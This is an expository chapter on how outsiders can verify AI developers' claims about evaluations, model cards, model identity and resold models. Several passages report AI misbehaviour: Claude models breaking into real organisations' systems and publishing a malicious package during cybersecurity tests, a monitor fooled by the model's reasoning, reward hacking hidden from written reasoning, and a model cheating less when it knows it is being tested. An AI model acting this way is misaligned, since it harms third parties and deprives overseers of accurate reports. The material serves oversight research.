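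Even a good inspection covers only the day it takes place, and the owner could ship the servers to China a week later. Location tests can run every hour, so regulators could use them for routine checks and send inspectors wherever chips stop responding. The inspectors should also visit a few sites where every chip responds on time, in case someone has tampered with the keys.

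## Evaluation results that developers report themselves

Developers test a model after training it and publish the scores. For a major hosted model, the scores usually appear in a *system card*, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers whether the model could help someone build chemical or biological weapons, break into computer systems or manipulate people. Other chapters cover how well the model's safeguards resist users who try to get around them, and the risk of losing control of the model.

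A customer or regulator can confirm in a few minutes that a developer's evaluation report has a chapter on each risk, but confirming even one of its scores is much harder, and often nobody outside the company can do it.

### What an outsider needs to repeat a test

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model scored 62% on a test of hacking skills. To check that score, an outsider needs the same model, questions and test conditions.

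The model that was tested is often unavailable to the public. In a post about outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI (2026) explains that some tests use custom configurations with lowered safeguards to measure what the model can do, not how the public version behaves. This is sensible, since refusals reveal little about a model's skills. But a customer who tries the same questions on the public version may get refusals and a much lower score.

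Developers also keep many test questions private, because published questions end up in training data and a detailed set of questions about making a pathogen could itself be dangerous. So readers of the system card see a percentage without knowing what the questions were or how hard they were.

A model's score depends on its working conditions, including the prompt, the tools and the budget. A model that can run code and search files will solve problems that it can't solve from memory. The number of attempts also affects the score. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A developer could truthfully report either figure for the same model. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, finds that scores are routinely published without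 the prompts, the settings that control how the model picks its words, or the name of whoever ran the test. In its database, the coalition treats each missing detail as a claim that the developer did not make.

Some of these omissions may be deliberate. *Don't Trust the Process* points out that companies in a race have reasons to misrepresent their systems' performance, and that they commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security when they limit outsiders' access.

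### How many claims outsiders could check

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, ICML 2026) measured how often developers release enough information to check their claims. It scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, could be verified directly from the information released with them.

The main causes of failure in the audit were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to something the test required. A developer that calls its model "much more resistant to misuse" has made an ambiguous claim, because nobody can tell what would count against it. "62% on a hacking test" is clearer but leaves out the prompt and the number of attempts. If the developer supplies those details but keeps the questions private, an outsider still can't run the test. Developers could fix the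 first two problems with a few more lines of text, but fixing the third means giving someone access. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at the failures in the audit.

Chaudhury tested whether each claim could be checked, not whether it was true, so the 21% does not measure honesty. The audit was also a small proof of concept. Even if its 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could be from about 13% to 33%.

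Mahule found a similar problem in a larger study, *From Claims to Compliance*, which graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many models. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported. The 38.1% can't be compared with the 21% from the previous study because the two studies used different scales.

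### Four scores between 51% and 67%

Outsiders who have both the model and the questions can still get a different score from the developer's. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta publishes, on 500 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their paper gives four scores:

| Conditions | MMLU score |
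|---|---|
| Meta's figure, with five solved examples in each prompt | 66.7% |
| Researchers' run at normal precision, with no examples | 58.9% |
| Compressed model, leaving out answers the grading program could not read | 57.4% |
| Compressed model, counting those answers as wrong | 51.4% |

The researchers attribute the 7.8-point gap between Meta's figure and their own to the prompts. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because the random error on 500 questions is only about four points either way. The prompts may not be the only cause, since the 66.7% matches the score Meta published for the base model, before the further training that produced the "Instruct" version. The paper cites a 2023 article on the first LLaMA models for the figure, but that article predates Llama 3.1 and doesn't contain the number.

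The last two scores come from the same set of answers. To save memory, the researchers had compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and the grading program could not read about a tenth of its answers. Counting those answers as wrong changes the score by six points. The researchers were not trying to make the model look good, and MMLU is a very simple test. A developer that wanted a better score could choose among many more such settings and report only the best result.

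### A test environment with the wrong description

Descriptions can also mislead developers when they run the tests. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during testing. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

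The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines had an internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Neither company knew the machines were online. One model had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and stole login details from it. Another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package.

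Anyone could have tested the prompt's statement about the environment by trying to open an outside website from one of the machines. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs live are among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

Anthropic's first search for such incidents was also incomplete. In July it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In a longer assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic reported that the search had missed a set of runs that also had access, including one that contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for actual signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

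The September assessment also withdrew Anthropic's July conclusion that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. Anthropic had reached that conclusion because the models regularly called the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it wrote.

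To test the written reasoning, Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded the package, from points partway through the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. The researchers also found that a new automated monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness, would have missed this incident because it accepted the reasoning's description of the environment as simulated.

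The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with Claude Mythos 5 in August, but that case does not involve a false description. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Penalising what a model writes

Testers read a model's written reasoning partly to find out whether it cheats. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally made that reasoning less reliable as evidence.

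During reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes earn a good grade through a shortcut, known as a *reward hack*, without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might instead change the program's tests so that they always pass. Developers can penalise such shortcuts. In Google's run, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

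*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's report. During training, hacking-related wording in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. Someone who judged the model only by its wording would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

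In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It does not show that the penalty caused more shortcuts, which might have become more common anyway. Google also analysed one small run that was not part of any production model. The finding supports only the limited lesson that pressure on a description can change the description without improving the behaviour. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

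The cases also support self-reporting. No outsider had the transcripts or training records that revealed these problems, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. The public knows about these problems because Anthropic and Google published findings that reflected badly on them. A developer could probably have kept such problems secret.

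### Independent re-runs

The most direct check on a reported score is for someone else to run the test. OpenAI has supported outside testing for some time, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists confirming safety claims and guarding against blind spots among the reasons. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026), also from OpenAI, recommends ways to design outside tests of a model's abilities and safeguards. According to the playbook, many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, with prompts written as though a user were asking a question.

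Tests of that kind are easy to repeat, but they miss much of what current models can do. In the Anthropic incidents, the model worked actively for between 10 and 34 hours per run, writing programs, scanning networks and trying one approach after another. To repeat such a test, an evaluator has to recreate the machines, tools and budget as well as the prompt. OpenAI's recommendations are useful, but the evaluators will be testing OpenAI's own models, and it also matters who appoints and pays them.

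To re-run an evaluation fairly, the evaluator needs the exact version the developer tested, permission to turn off its safeguards, the developer's prompts and tools, and the complete transcripts. Few outsiders get all of this. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is an example of broader access. METR is investigating the four incidents. It can read transcripts from outside the period in which they happened and talk to Anthropic's employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

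Broader access also creates risks, because outside evaluators often work with models that lack their normal safeguards and may have weaker security than the developer. One outside partner built the environments in all four Anthropic incidents, and two of OpenAI's outside testers reported that models had gone beyond the intended limits of a test. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners who run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. A regulator that demands independent re-runs would need similar rules, and someone would have to inspect the test machines to confirm that they are isolated instead of accepting a statement that they are.

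### Held-out tests

Repeating the developer's test won't reveal that the model had already seen the questions. A *held-out test* consists of questions that the developer could not have used in training. Suppose a model can genuinely solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, but a fifth of the questions on a public test were in its training data. If it remembers the answers to all of those, it will score

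0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%.

The model will score about 60% on new questions of the same difficulty. With 1,000 questions in each test, chance would rarely produce an eight-point gap between the old and new scores. With 100 it easily could, so a small held-out test may miss a substantial amount of memorisation. The evaluator also has to make the new questions as hard as the old ones, because otherwise the gap might only reflect a difference in difficulty.

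Writing 1,000 good questions is expensive, and evaluators can't count on using them twice. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question during the first test. The developer may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator has no simple way to check. Running the model on the evaluator's machines would solve this, but the developer would have to hand over the model's weights.

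### Attestable Audits, step by step

Schnabl and colleagues designed their protocol for this situation. It runs the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the sealed area of a processor introduced earlier, so that neither side sees the other's secrets:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. The TEE starts from publicly known software, creates an encryption key, and signs an attestation that covers both. The developer and the auditor check that it is running the software they expected.
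3. The developer encrypts the model and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test program and the questions.
4. The TEE runs the test program on the model in an isolated compartment and produces one overall result.
5. The TEE signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the record in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Otherwise, it returns the answer with a signed record that links it to the audited model and its score.

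The record ties the score to one model and one test. If the developer later replaces the model, or the auditor drops the hardest questions, the hashes will no longer match. The protocol also catches honest mistakes, such as attaching one model's results to another.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and tested it with the compressed Llama model. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a summarisation test, and ToxicChat, which measures how often a model gives toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the tests on an ordinary processor and on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for language models. The GPU ran the uncompressed model.

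| | TEE | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Using the TEE costs about 48 times as much as using a GPU. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure compares an ordinary processor with the GPU, and the TEE costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor. A test that uses ten million tokens would cost $12 and take about 14 hours on the GPU, compared with $580 and about nine weeks in a single TEE.

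Most of the overhead comes from running a language model without a GPU, not from the sealing. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to be as little as fivefold on GPUs that have a built-in sealed mode. In 2025 that mode was still limited to one chip at a time, which ruled out the largest models.

The protocol has an optional step for models that are too large to fit. A TEE compresses the full model and signs a record of both versions' hashes, and the auditor tests the compressed version. Schnabl and colleagues regard the compressed model as a valid approximation of the full one, but the signed record proves only that it was derived from the full model. In their tests, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the full model. A difference of that size would matter to a regulator that required a minimum score, and compression could also change how often a model refuses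 dangerous requests.

Everyone must also trust the maker of the sealed hardware, in this case Amazon. Running the same audit on hardware from several makers would let people choose which attestation to believe. But each additional maker's hardware would also hold the model and the questions, and a flaw in any of these systems could leak them.

Reuel and colleagues point out that regulators may also want proof that safety measures such as output filters are in place. To show this, a certificate would have to cover the whole system that the auditor tested, including the filters, and not only the weights.

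### What a zero-knowledge proof would cost

A zero-knowledge proof of the model's answers would remove the need to trust a hardware maker. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues dismissed one such system as orders of magnitude slower than their own. Newer systems have since narrowed the gap, most recently Anthropic's FlashProve.

If the price rises in proportion to the computing, FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times would bring the $12 test to between $840 and $1,140. That compares with $580 in the 2025 TEE, or about $60 if the overhead falls to five times. These figures are rough because they combine measurements from different models and machines. But for a short test, even the highest is small next to the $300,000 or more that an audit of a leading AI company might cost. The overhead would matter much more for tests in which thousands of agents work for hours.

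To prove a score, a developer has to show both that the model gave the answers and that they were graded correctly. Proving the grading adds very little work for a multiple-choice test, but if another language model grades the answers, the proof has to cover that model as well.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can keep a held-out test secret from the developer, unlike zero-knowledge proofs. A developer that generates a zero-knowledge proof runs the model itself, so it needs the test questions. In the TEE protocol designed by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer never sees them.

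### Whether the test measures safety

A valid proof that a developer ran a test does not show that the test was good. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, suggests three questions for judging a claim about an AI system: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can help answer only the second question.

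The TEE can prove that the compressed model gave toxic replies to 2.4% of the ToxicChat prompts. A company could advertise that result as "cryptographically verified safety", even though a test for rude or hateful replies doesn't measure whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The result is also weak evidence of how the model would hold up against a determined attacker, because only about 1.78% of the prompts, or roughly nine in a run of 500, try to trick the model into ignoring its rules.

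Scher and Thiergart expected this to remain a problem even if engineers solved the difficulties of secure testing, because the science of evaluation was still at an early stage. The Anthropic incidents support their view. The company's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. An auditor could have repeated every test in the system card, got the same scores, and still missed the problem.

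A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added one sentence to tell it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The study took a few days and used a single task, and its author calls the result very tentative. If the effect is general, a developer could run a test honestly and have an auditor confirm the score, while customers get a model that cheats several times as often as it did in the test.

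## Model cards on open model repositories

For most models that anyone can download, the only description is a *model card*, a short document that the uploader publishes with the files. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the idea after researchers found that commercial face-recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, a flaw discovered only after the systems were in use. The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections, which cover intended use, evaluation data, ethical considerations and test results for separate groups of people, among other things. The card for a smile detector, for example, would give its error rate for older women as well as overall. The paper makes an exception for training data, because developers might be unable to describe it.

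On Hugging Face, the uploader writes the entire model card, a text file whose header has machine-readable fields for the licence, the training datasets and the *base model*, the parent that the uploader started from. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that the base-model field is optional and that nobody verifies it. They cite an earlier study in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent.

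### Missing information and false information

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, made the first large survey of these cards. In October 2022 they found 74,970 models on Hugging Face, of which 32,111 had a card. They give this share as 44.2%, though the division comes to 42.8%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program then searched each card for keywords that indicate particular sections:

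| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A completed section may not mean that the developer thought about the subject. Model-building software automatically wrote about 85% of the environmental sections.

More recent surveys find similar gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) extracted information from the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found training datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and safety risk assessments for 10%. Popular models do better. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found text about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) sampled 100 cards and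 found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20% covered interpretability (how people can understand the model's decisions).

All these surveys measured what information was missing from model cards, and none checked whether the rest was true. A false card can do more harm than an empty one, because a user who finds no safety results at least knows to look for some.

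Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, came closer to testing whether model cards are accurate. They took the 500 most downloaded models for classifying text as positive, negative or neutral, checked the cards by hand and ran the models. They found that 96% of the cards gave no information about bias, risks and limitations, and about 60% reported no score. Of the models they could compare, about 88% scored lower in the researchers' tests than their cards reported, and the paper concludes that the developers of these models overstated their performance.

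That conclusion goes too far, because the 88% doesn't show how many cards are false. Almost none of the cards described the test data in detail, so the researchers used other datasets from similar fields. A model might correctly classify 90% of film reviews but only 70% of tweets, and a card that reports the 90% would be accurate. The 88% is still good evidence that scores on cards don't predict performance on other datasets.

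### Signing and hashing the files

Customers of a hosted model can only send it prompts. Someone who downloads a model's weights can hash them, search them for malicious code, compare them with other models and run any test without the developer's permission. The developer can't replace the downloaded copy or see the test questions.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a system for signing models. When a developer signs a model, an online service checks the developer's identity and issues a certificate that lasts just long enough for one signature. The signature covers the hashes of the model's files. A public log records the signature, which helps a company notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name. Users can recompute the hashes and check who signed them. According to Google (2025), which helped to develop the system, this lets users verify that they have exactly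 the model its developers created.

If the card is among the signed files, a valid signature also shows that nobody has edited it since it was signed, but not that it was ever accurate. Users have to check the signature, too. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, but that users still have to check these signatures manually when they download a model.

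Many people run a *quantised*, or compressed, copy of a model that someone else has made from the developer's signed file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression under known conditions and compare the hashes, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment. The problem looks fixable, because once the researchers worked out two settings that the cards for four repositories had omitted, they could reproduce seven of eight files exactly.

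### Scanning for malicious code

Some model files can run code on a user's computer as soon as a program loads them. The best-known such format is *pickle*. *DITTO* (2026) found pickle models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face scans uploaded files with its own tools and those of outside security companies. A scanner can't reject every file that contains code because, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains, the code is not always malicious.

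The scanner presented in *DITTO* detected all 92 malicious models in a test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Malicious models are probably much rarer in practice than in this test. If one model in 10,000 were malicious, a scanner with the same error rates would raise about 70 false alarms for each malicious model it detected.

A scan result can itself be a misleading label. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes malicious test files that a model-sharing site labelled "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format. Users need to know whether a scanner examined the file and found nothing or could not examine it.

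### Testing declared ancestry

A false entry in the base-model field can hide a licence violation or a known defect in the parent. In July 2025 an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlation between one statistical pattern in the two models' weights was 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied it. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA partly so that anyone could repeat such an analysis. It works as follows:

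1. The program reads the index at the start of the model's files to find where each layer's weights are.
2. It chooses which weights to sample using a fixed rule based on each layer's position and function. Two models of the same shape therefore give samples from the same places. Each large block of weights yields about 524,000 numbers.
3. It computes four kinds of evidence: how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, the values of some small sets of weights, the similarity of the sampled weights, and a mathematical summary of the large blocks that stays the same if someone reorders their rows and columns.
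4. It compares these with stored records of 37 well-known base models.
5. A formula turns the evidence for each candidate parent into a probability. The program reports a match at 90% or more and calls anything from 50% to 90% inconclusive.

The similarity of two samples *x* and *y* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|).

Identical samples score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. A 4-bit copy of the language model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

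For a model with seven billion parameters, the program downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. It runs in about two minutes on an ordinary computer without a graphics chip. In a test with 13 models of known ancestry, it identified all 13 parents and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models.

The test was small, as Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge. Even if all the comparisons were independent, the results would be consistent with missing a fifth of parents and with a false-match rate of almost 3%. Each scan makes up to 37 comparisons, so even a false-match rate of 0.1% per comparison would produce a false match in about one in 28 scans of a model unrelated to all 37. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed parent, and the program reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with a given ancestry.

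Ordinary fine-tuning rarely hides a model's ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) could still link the mathematics model Llemma to its parent, Llama 2, after further training on 750 billion tokens. Deliberate disguise is harder to detect. Someone can rearrange a model's internal units without changing its answers, which defeats three of modelDNA's four kinds of evidence. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a score that such rearrangement does not affect. In tests mostly on very small models, the score separated related from unrelated models perfectly, but it can't tell which of two related models came first. Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because the new model inherits none of the old one's weights.

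Another method compares the models' behaviour and doesn't require their weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models up to 3,000 short random prompts and counted how often the suspected child and parent produced the same next token. They reported a match only if the two agreed significantly more often than the child agreed with any of a set of unrelated models. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models. Their test appears to be less accurate than modelDNA, but they evaluated it on far more models.

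### Re-running the reported benchmarks

Of the four checks, only running the model again tests a card's claims about behaviour. This often takes little compute, but even with open weights, readers can check a reported score only if the card describes the test, and almost none of the cards that Kadasi and colleagues examined did.

### A card copied from the parent

Suppose a company releases a chat model whose card lists a 97% refusal rate on a public test of harmful requests. A start-up fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations in which the assistant always does what the customer asks. The new model would refuse only 80% of the requests in the same test, but the start-up copies the safety section of the old card without repeating the test.

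The start-up's signature on the new model is valid, and the malware scan finds nothing because the files contain no malicious code. The ancestry test correctly confirms the declared parent, but a buyer might take this as a reason to trust the parent's safety results. Similar weights are poor evidence of similar behaviour. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, one fine-tuned model had a similarity of 0.9998 to its parent, and the program misclassified it as a copy.

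Re-running the safety test would reveal the problem. With 200 of the requests, the evaluator would expect about 160 refusals instead of 194, a gap far too large to be due to chance. A fall from 97% to 96% would mean only two fewer refusals, which could easily be chance. The test would also not detect changes it doesn't measure, such as a new tendency to invent refund policies.

Hashing could have given an earlier warning if the company had included the hash of the tested weights in its safety results, because the new model's hash would not have matched. Ordinary model signing doesn't create this link between a model and its test results. Sigstore plans to add tamper-proof records of such information. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, has the same aim in its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

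### Bills of materials for AI

An *AI bill of materials* is an inventory of a model's components and origins, such as its parent model, datasets and licences, in a standard format that programs can read. The idea comes from software, where companies use similar lists to find products that contain a faulty component.

Critics can object that this only standardises the label, and Erfan and colleagues' results support them. The researchers used a program that turns a model's Hugging Face page into a bill of materials. All 97,940 bills contained every required field, such as a serial number and a format version, so all of them would have passed a check for those fields. Almost all had a description of the model, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than placeholder text.

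The program may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any model, although *Learning From the Best* describes one on the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion. But even a program that converted cards perfectly would copy any errors on them.

A standard format makes declarations easier to test automatically. A program can't reliably test the sentence "we built on a popular open model", but it can pass the name in a base-model field to an ancestry test such as modelDNA. At two minutes per model, modelDNA could scan 97,940 models in about 136 days on one computer, or about a day and a half on 100 computers. It could confirm only parents in its database, and it would have no claim to test for models that declare no parent. Programs could also recompute hashes, look for missing licence texts and repeat benchmarks whose settings are in the file.

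Erfan and colleagues recommend that these tools check the quality of the information as well as whether it is present. They also describe AIBoMGen, a tool that creates a signed bill of materials during training and records hashes of the datasets. Some fields are harder to check automatically. For example, "Not suitable for medical advice" is a judgement about risk, and testing it would require medical questions and someone qualified to mark the answers.

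## Model names: whether users get the model that was tested

Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so they can identify it only by name, and safety reports use the same name. If a provider reports that a model refuses 97% of harmful requests, a bank that builds a chatbot on the service with that name will assume the figure applies to its chatbot.

A model's name covers much more than its weights. Ristea and Mavroudis, in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list other things that can affect the answers, including the *system prompt* (standing instructions the provider adds to each conversation), the filters that block misuse, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and the serving software. Providers update all of these when they choose, often without changing the name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable,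 and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

Regulators have also had trouble identifying model versions. After reports in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings and American state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI released to fix the problem.

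### When a name is stable

Ristea and Mavroudis call a name *stable* over some context, such as a period, a country or a group of users, if it leads to the same configuration whenever anyone in that context uses it. A name can be stable for a week but not a year, or for American users but not European ones. A safety claim is bound, in the sense introduced earlier, only if the name is stable wherever and whenever people rely on the claim.

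Citing the 97% refusal rate therefore means claiming both that a tested configuration refused 97% of the requests and that the bank's customers now get that configuration. If a researcher repeats the test and gets 85%, she can't tell whether the original result was wrong, her method was different, or the provider has changed the service.

Dated names such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" are supposed to refer to fixed versions of a model, and researchers widely treat them that way. OpenAI has also returned a code called *system_fingerprint* with each answer. According to its documentation, this code identifies the configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They always used the same prompt, settings and account, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

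| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the most common code | Different codes in 11,600 answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the most stable dated model name returned 37 different codes in two months. An auditor who recorded the code on the day of a safety test would usually see a different one later, and couldn't tell from that whether the model itself had changed.

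Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the names was stable enough, including the dated ones. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that the code can't tie a test result to a model. By their own definition, a name is unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, and the study reports no comparison of the answers returned with different codes. The 37 codes could belong to 37 groups of servers that run identical weights. OpenAI now describes the code as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface, so customers have even less evidence of which model they are getting.

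### Routine change and deliberate substitution

Most changes made under the same model name are probably ordinary maintenance. A provider fixes a filter, moves to new hardware, tries an update on a tenth of its users or follows a different rule in one country. None of this is deceptive, but the old test result may no longer apply. If providers announced such changes, auditors could repeat the relevant tests.

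Deliberate substitution is harder to deal with. Song lists ways a provider could save money without telling customers. It could switch to a smaller model when demand is high, compress the weights, drop the early part of a long conversation, shorten the model's reasoning or reuse an answer to a similar question. If it did this for only a small share of requests, customers could not detect it from the text. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a provider could change a model and then tune the new version to give the old answers to questions auditors are likely to ask.

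A test that works well when an honest provider changes its service may be useless against a dishonest one, which will try to defeat it. An honest provider has no reason to obstruct the test and may even help with it.

### The reseller audit

Resellers can profit by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, among other places, so unofficial resellers sell access instead. China's Ministry of State Security warned on 8 June that some of these services pass off low-grade models as high-end ones, according to *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (China News Weekly, 2026).

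*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose web addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of these. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the resellers, and four resellers had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

The researchers examined three popular resellers in depth between September and December 2025. They tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 *endpoints* (addresses to which a customer's program sends requests for a model). Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a few carefully chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the replies most resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. Replies from another three endpoints matched the advertised model, but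 less closely than usual. Two resellers sold a model as GPT-5 whose replies most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full GPT-5 price.

Test errors probably explain few of the mismatches. When Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap on six endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest samples and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But only three of the six endpoints were honest, so the error rate for other models could be higher. Four of the 11 mismatches also pointed to a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a reseller trying to cut costs would have little reason to supply.

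Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of which model is running, not as proof, and they do not infer that the operator meant to deceive anyone. They also don't extend their results to the other 14 resellers. Passing the test does not prove that the model is genuine, because a good enough imitation would also pass.

Their results for Gemini-2.5-flash show that a model can pass an identity check and still perform far worse than the official version. LLMmap matched the advertised model at all three resellers, though only loosely at one. But on MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam, the model scored 83.82% through Google's official service and about 37% through each reseller. The researchers suggest that the resellers supplied the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced, which would save money, but they could not confirm this. The three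 resellers' answers matched the official ones at nearly the same rate (49.57% to 49.65%), which could mean that they share a supplier or a fault.

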